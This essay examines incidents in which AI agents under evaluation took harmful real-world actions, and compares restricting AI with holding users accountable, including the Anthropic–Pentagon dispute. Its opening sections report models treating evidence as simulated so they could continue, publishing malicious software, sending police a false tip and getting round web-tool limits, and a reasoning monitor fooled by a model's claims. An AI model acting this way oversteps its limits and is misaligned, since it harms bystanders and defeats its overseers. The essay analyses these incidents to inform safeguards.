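Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three cases mainly as operational failures, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the internet was real, it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were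 too willing to cause harm to finish a task. The research model stopped partly by luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Despite this improvement, an agent that might do this three times in ten still needs a sandbox.

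Anthropic had removed the usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the tests relied largely on the network setting. The company later checked which of its existing and new safeguards would have caught the three cases it studied in depth. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

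Anthropic also lost time because of the missing limits. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also searched about 481 million records for similar cases. Checking the network connection before each test would have taken far less time.

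The company now asks testers to do that, to confirm that each exercise has a solution, and to monitor the agent as it works. It also tells them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the agent does have access, the second sentence is false and doesn't tell the agent to stay offline. None of these precautions makes a model less able to solve the exercise.

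### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

In October, Anthropic disclosed milder problems from a wider range of tests and from its staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a fee or access token, and worked around limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

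In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July about an unsolved killing. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, a delay the police called unacceptable.

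Faster monitoring would have shortened the delay but might not have stopped the tip, since submitting a form takes only a moment. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. That would help with a break-in that lasts for hours, but to prevent a single harmful click, a system has to check the action before it happens.

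Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company dropped some public tests or moved them offline, and that its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in its trials. Such tools should at least stop known cases, so it makes sense to test them on new ones before restoring access.

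The suspension makes it harder to learn how models behave on real websites, which is where these problems appeared. Offline copies can also fail. In one test, the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted a real government form. A narrower rule that let agents read live pages but required approval to submit anything would have given Anthropic a chance to stop both the form and the police tip while keeping much of the testing. That rule wouldn't have been enough to stop models from obtaining data they weren't supposed to reach, so those tests would still need limits on which sites and services the agent could use.

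## Can holding users accountable replace restrictions?

Filters, bans and limits on agents are meant to prevent harm, but they also hinder some legitimate work. The main alternative is accountable use, which means letting people use AI widely while identifying them, recording what they do and holding someone responsible for any harm.

The filter in an earlier example stopped 99 of the 100 harmful requests in a million but wrongly blocked 9,999 legitimate ones. Suppose the threat of punishment would instead deter 60 of the 100 and block nobody. Accountability would then let through 39 more harmful requests than the filter but avoid 9,999 wrongful blocks. If we ignore the burden of identifying and recording people, accountability is the better policy as long as a harmful request does less than about 256 times as much damage as a wrongful block. So accountability can be better than a fairly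 accurate filter when misuse does modest damage, but not when misuse could be catastrophic.

### The case for governing use

Some people argue that nobody can make a general-purpose tool harmless, so the law should deal with what people do with it. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, makes a short version of this case in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, a letter from the week of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He argues that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, because whether it causes harm depends on how people use it. He contrasts this with an aeroplane, which may crash if it is badly built, even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Ng wants to eliminate harmful applications, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, but thinks it is a mistake to talk about making the technology itself safe.

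The laptop comparison suits chatbots better than agents, because a person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet, although its testers had meant it to attack only a fictional target. A model that can do this for users with no bad intent has a fault in its construction, like Ng's aeroplane.

Jeremy Howard, who objected to Fable 5's limits on AI research, had made a longer argument three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He compares AI models to computers and pens, which anyone can use for harm. He argues that the only way to rule out misuse is to let nobody use the full model directly and to give the public a narrow, controlled service instead. Companies and governments with the full model would then have an enormous advantage, and everyone else would have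 a strong reason to steal it or build their own. He would therefore regulate the use of models rather than their development. People who do harm with AI would be liable, but toolmakers generally wouldn't be unless they were negligent or directly contributed to the harm.

Howard also supports some rules that apply before harm occurs. He would make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, require safety checks before some of these connections, and secure places such as chemical laboratories.

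Howard's distinction between development and use can be hard to apply. He writes that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing its models' capabilities, a normal part of development. Howard could reply that OpenAI was the user during the tests and should be liable for the damage. That seems right, but it means liability for use covers much of what developers do before release.

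The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* why a model often can't recognise misuse. Someone planning a phishing attack might scan social media for targets, write each one a personal message and then use the passwords the targets give away. A model that writes one persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because only the attacker's own software connects the steps. A filter strict enough to block the phishing email would also block legitimate marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanning, browser protections and staff training.

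Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than precautionary rules do, but they worry that it is hard to prove what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits could discourage useful development. They prefer resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their argument supports protecting potential victims more than punishing users.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that government restrictions on what AI companies may release are unfair because they burden companies and users who have harmed nobody. They also offer a precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far better than unaided people can. Defenders adopted these tools, and software became more secure. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions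 were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing for these services and to reward people who report flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why this hasn't happened. Resilience requires many public bodies to cooperate and spend money, while a president can restrict a company with one order. This is a serious problem for their proposal, since an unprotected hospital is still at risk even if protecting it would have been the better policy. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

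Rules on use can also coexist with rules on the product. An article in Lawfare points out that US regulators approve a new aeroplane before it flies, while other rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it may land.

### What accountable use needs

Accountable use has six working parts, and some of them already exist in a limited form.

| Part | What it is for | Closest existing example |
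|---|---|---|
| Identified users | Giving investigators a person or firm to pursue | Identity checks for verified access |
| Records of actions | Showing what happened | Data retention for verified users |
| A named responsible person | Stopping staff from blaming one another or the AI | The administrator who controls a firm's verified access |
| Outside audit | Checking the records and the rules independently | Third-party tests of new models |
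| Incident reporting | Warning others and revealing patterns | The EU AI Act's duty on providers |
| Liability or sanctions | Making harm expensive for whoever causes it | Accident law, criminal law and account bans |

Records do little to prevent harm unless someone reads them in time. The AI models flagged only a few violations by the unskilled hacker described earlier, and Anthropic took over two months to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In both cases, the records helped explain the harm but didn't prevent it.

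The responsible person also needs real control over the risk. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts missed the dangerous command, so blaming whoever clicked "approve" would mostly punish ordinary inattention. It makes more sense to hold the manager responsible who decides whether an agent runs in a sandbox and whether it can reach the customer database.

The terms of an audit limit its independence. Asawa and Gonzalez note that AI companies decide which outsiders may examine a model and when, what they may look at, and how much they may publish. An auditor can therefore miss whatever the company leaves out.

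The EU AI Act requires providers to report certain incidents and lets European regulators share what they learn with American ones. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that this duty has important limits, and argues that regulators should interpret the rules according to their purpose so that events like the Hugging Face break-in are reported. It also cites the RubyGems incident in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026 to show the risk of underreporting.

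There is hardly any evidence on how much these measures reduce harm from AI. Anthropic's analysis of the accounts it banned shows that a company can identify some attackers from its records, but not how many people the risk of a ban deterred or how many banned users came back under another name. A company could learn more by introducing identity checks in some regions before others and comparing rates of misuse, though it would need to find out whether attackers had moved to another service.

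### When penalties after the fact work

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) works out when liability, the threat of having to pay for harm, is enough to make people careful. He compares it with rules that apply in advance, using four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible can pay, whether they are likely to be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

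**Who knows the risk.** If the government can't tell how dangerous an act is, it does better to wait and penalise actual harm. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, describes the opposite case, an insecticide that the government knows causes cancer but its users think is safe. The threat of a penalty won't make those users careful, so a ban or a warning works better. With AI, users know what they plan to do, while the developer usually knows more about what the model can do and how it goes wrong.

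**Whether they can pay.** Suppose a firm runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 billion in harm and has $10 million in assets. The expected harm is

0.001 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000,

but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only

0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000.

It would therefore spend at most $10,000 to remove a risk, even though removing it is worth up to $1 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such firms also have little reason to buy insurance. Full cover at a fair price would cost this firm $1 million, and 99 percent of that would pay for losses it would never have to bear.

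The type of liability makes some difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers proper. Suppose an $8,000 precaution would halve the risk. Under strict liability, the firm has no financial reason to take it, because doing so reduces its expected liability by only $5,000. Under the negligence rule, it has a reason if courts treat the precaution as part of proper care, because spending $8,000 then removes the whole $10,000 in expected liability. Under either rule, the firm has no financial reason to spend $50,000 on halving the risk, although this would prevent $500,000 in expected harm.

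A fine for skipping the precaution could persuade the firm to take it. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, any fine above $500,000 makes skipping the $50,000 precaution cost more on average than taking it, and the firm can afford to pay that much. Shavell points out more generally that a penalty for a dangerous act can be much smaller than one for the rare disaster it might cause, so it also works on people with fewer assets. Accountable use could include such penalties, for instance for running an agent on a live hospital system without a sandbox, but the government would have to know which precautions matter.

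**Whether anyone catches them.** When some people escape liability, those who don't should pay more. According to Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, if the chance of being held liable is q, damages should be the harm divided by q. Suppose an AI service knows the real identity of 80 percent of those who cause harm, it still has the records in 90 percent of those cases, investigators trace half of the remaining cases, and a court can reach half of the people they trace. The chance of liability is then

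0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18,

so someone who does $100,000 of harm should pay about $556,000. If that person has only $50,000, the expected penalty is $9,000, and a fraud that earns $20,000 would still be worth committing.

Shavell reports estimates that lawyers, courts and the time of those involved in liability claims cost at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only after harm, while everyone has to comply with a rule. If 10,000 firms use an agent and five a year each do $20,000 of harm, the courts and lawyers might cost about $100,000 on top of the compensation. Inspecting every firm for $500 would cost $5 million.

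Shavell concludes that liability should mainly control ordinary accident risks and direct rules should constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

When users can't pay for the harm they cause, the law could make someone with control over them pay instead, most obviously the developer. This would be fair in one respect, since Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies underinvest in safety partly because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. But a developer that had to pay for its users' crimes would have a strong incentive to vet them and filter their requests. Moving liability from users to developers would therefore bring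 back many of the restrictions that holding users accountable was meant to replace.

### A data leak, a cyberattack and a biological weapon

The four tests give very different answers for different kinds of harm.

| Test | Employee leaks confidential data | Criminal uses AI for a cyberattack | Someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The employer knows how sensitive the data is | The attacker knows the purpose, and the developer knows what the model adds | Specialists and governments know most |
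| Can they pay? | The employer usually can | Often not, if the damage is large | No |
| Will anyone catch them? | Often, on work computers | Often not, especially abroad | Perhaps, but possibly after many deaths |
| What does enforcement cost? | Little for most leaks | A lot, because investigators must trace the attack | Little compared with the harm |

Holding users accountable works best for data leaks at work. An employer can say which data is off limits, provide an approved tool, keep records and discipline people who ignore the rules. Customers can sue the employer, which can usually pay for a leak of ordinary size. Harsh penalties could backfire, though, because many employees already hide their use of AI, and fear of punishment would give them another reason to hide a mistake. An employer that wants to hear about leaks quickly should treat hiding a leak as worse than causing one by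 mistake.

Whether accountability can replace restrictions on cyberattacks depends on who is attacking. A registered penetration-testing firm should stay within its permissions because it could lose its clients, assets and reputation. A criminal working under a false name has none of these to lose. A developer can therefore rely more on accountability for the firm and more on filters for everyone else, which is roughly how verified access works. Better security at the targets helps protect against misuse by either one.

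Liability is almost useless against biological weapons. No user could pay for the damage from an epidemic, and someone prepared to kill thousands of people may not fear prison. Even supporters of governing use rely on prevention for this threat. Howard wants to secure laboratories and perhaps DNA printers, and Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These are restrictions too, so the disagreement is mostly about where restrictions should apply.

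Screening orders inconveniences only people who buy the materials, while a broad filter on the model also blocks students' questions. Screening also works whichever model the buyer used, or if they used none. But a supplier can miss a dangerous order, and a filter might have stopped the same person earlier. With harm this large, it is worth having both, provided the filter still adds useful protection after we allow for other sources of the same information.

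### Attackers out of reach and the cost of records

The plainest objection to waiting for harm is that compensation can't undo a death. The law can punish dangerous acts before they succeed, as it already does with attempted murder. But that would work against a plot only if someone noticed the preparations, which again requires someone to keep records and read them.

Anonymous and foreign attackers are a bigger problem for accountability. An attacker who uses a stolen account may lead investigators to its innocent owner, and a court in one country often can't reach a hacker in another. A filter can still stop a foreign attacker whom no court can punish, if the attacker has no good substitute for the restricted system. Supporters of accountability can reply that many of these attackers also get around restrictions, which is true of those who do have a good substitute.

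Open-weight models are a problem for both restrictions and accountability, because their developers can neither filter nor record what people do with them. An attack may still leave traces on the victim's systems, and hacking is a crime whichever tool the hacker used. So the spread of open-weight models weakens ordinary criminal law less than it weakens any system based on AI companies' records. It weakens resilience least, because a patched server is protected from attacks that rely on the old flaw, whichever model the attacker uses.

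Keeping records also harms people who have done nothing wrong. At the error rates of the better filter in the earlier example, staff reviewing every flagged request would read about 1,000 innocent ones to find 99 harmful ones. Reading a request is less disruptive than blocking it, but the request may concern someone's illness or a client's secrets. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to giving models extensive personal information to help them judge users' intentions, because it creates new ways for that information to leak.

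A company can reduce these harms by deleting records after a fixed period, letting customers store their own, and requiring a specific reason before anyone opens them. Each measure makes misuse somewhat harder to detect. A developer that removes its filters but records everyone still faces a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because its users lose privacy instead of having requests refused.

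### Who answers for lawful uses?

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, fought over whether a developer may rule out uses that the law allows. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks. The department demanded "all lawful use" of Claude. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

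On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. His department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation under the narrower law, which requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law, which also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits that description. The judges had no reason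 to doubt the company's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

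In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Varona (2026) in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

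The department's position is close to pure accountable use, in which the user decides what to do within the law and answers for it. There is a good argument for this when the user is an elected government. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a military can't plan properly around a tool that may refuse an order its commanders consider lawful.

But the government does badly on two of Shavell's tests. People harmed by secret surveillance may never find out, in which case they can't sue. And a developer may know better than the department how often its model makes mistakes, which matters a great deal if the model chooses whom to shoot. Limiting the government to "lawful" uses also rules out less than it seems to. In an interview with Mounk, the policy analyst Dean Ball explained that the government can't tap an American's phone without a warrant except in extraordinary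 circumstances, but can often acquire data by other means. A model that can search and combine such data makes it far more revealing, even if the law on acquiring it hasn't changed.

The designation also went further than refusing to buy, since the department could have ended the contract and chosen another supplier if it had only wanted a model without these limits. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, told the court that the ruling could discourage developers from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also argued that the department had announced its decision first and gave its reasons later.

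The ruling gives companies that sell to the department a legal reason to avoid restrictions, regardless of their effect on safety. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 created the opposite incentive. Within four months, two parts of the government had penalised the company, one for limits it considered too strict and the other for limits it considered too weak.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the executive branch to get approval from Congress before it deploys AI in certain high-risk ways. It argues that Congress can't write rules in advance for every choice involved in building such a system, and that the public shouldn't have to rely on the executive's good faith. Elected representatives would set the limits instead of a private company. The approval requirement would still restrict use in advance, which makes sense because the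 executive branch is so hard to hold accountable afterwards.
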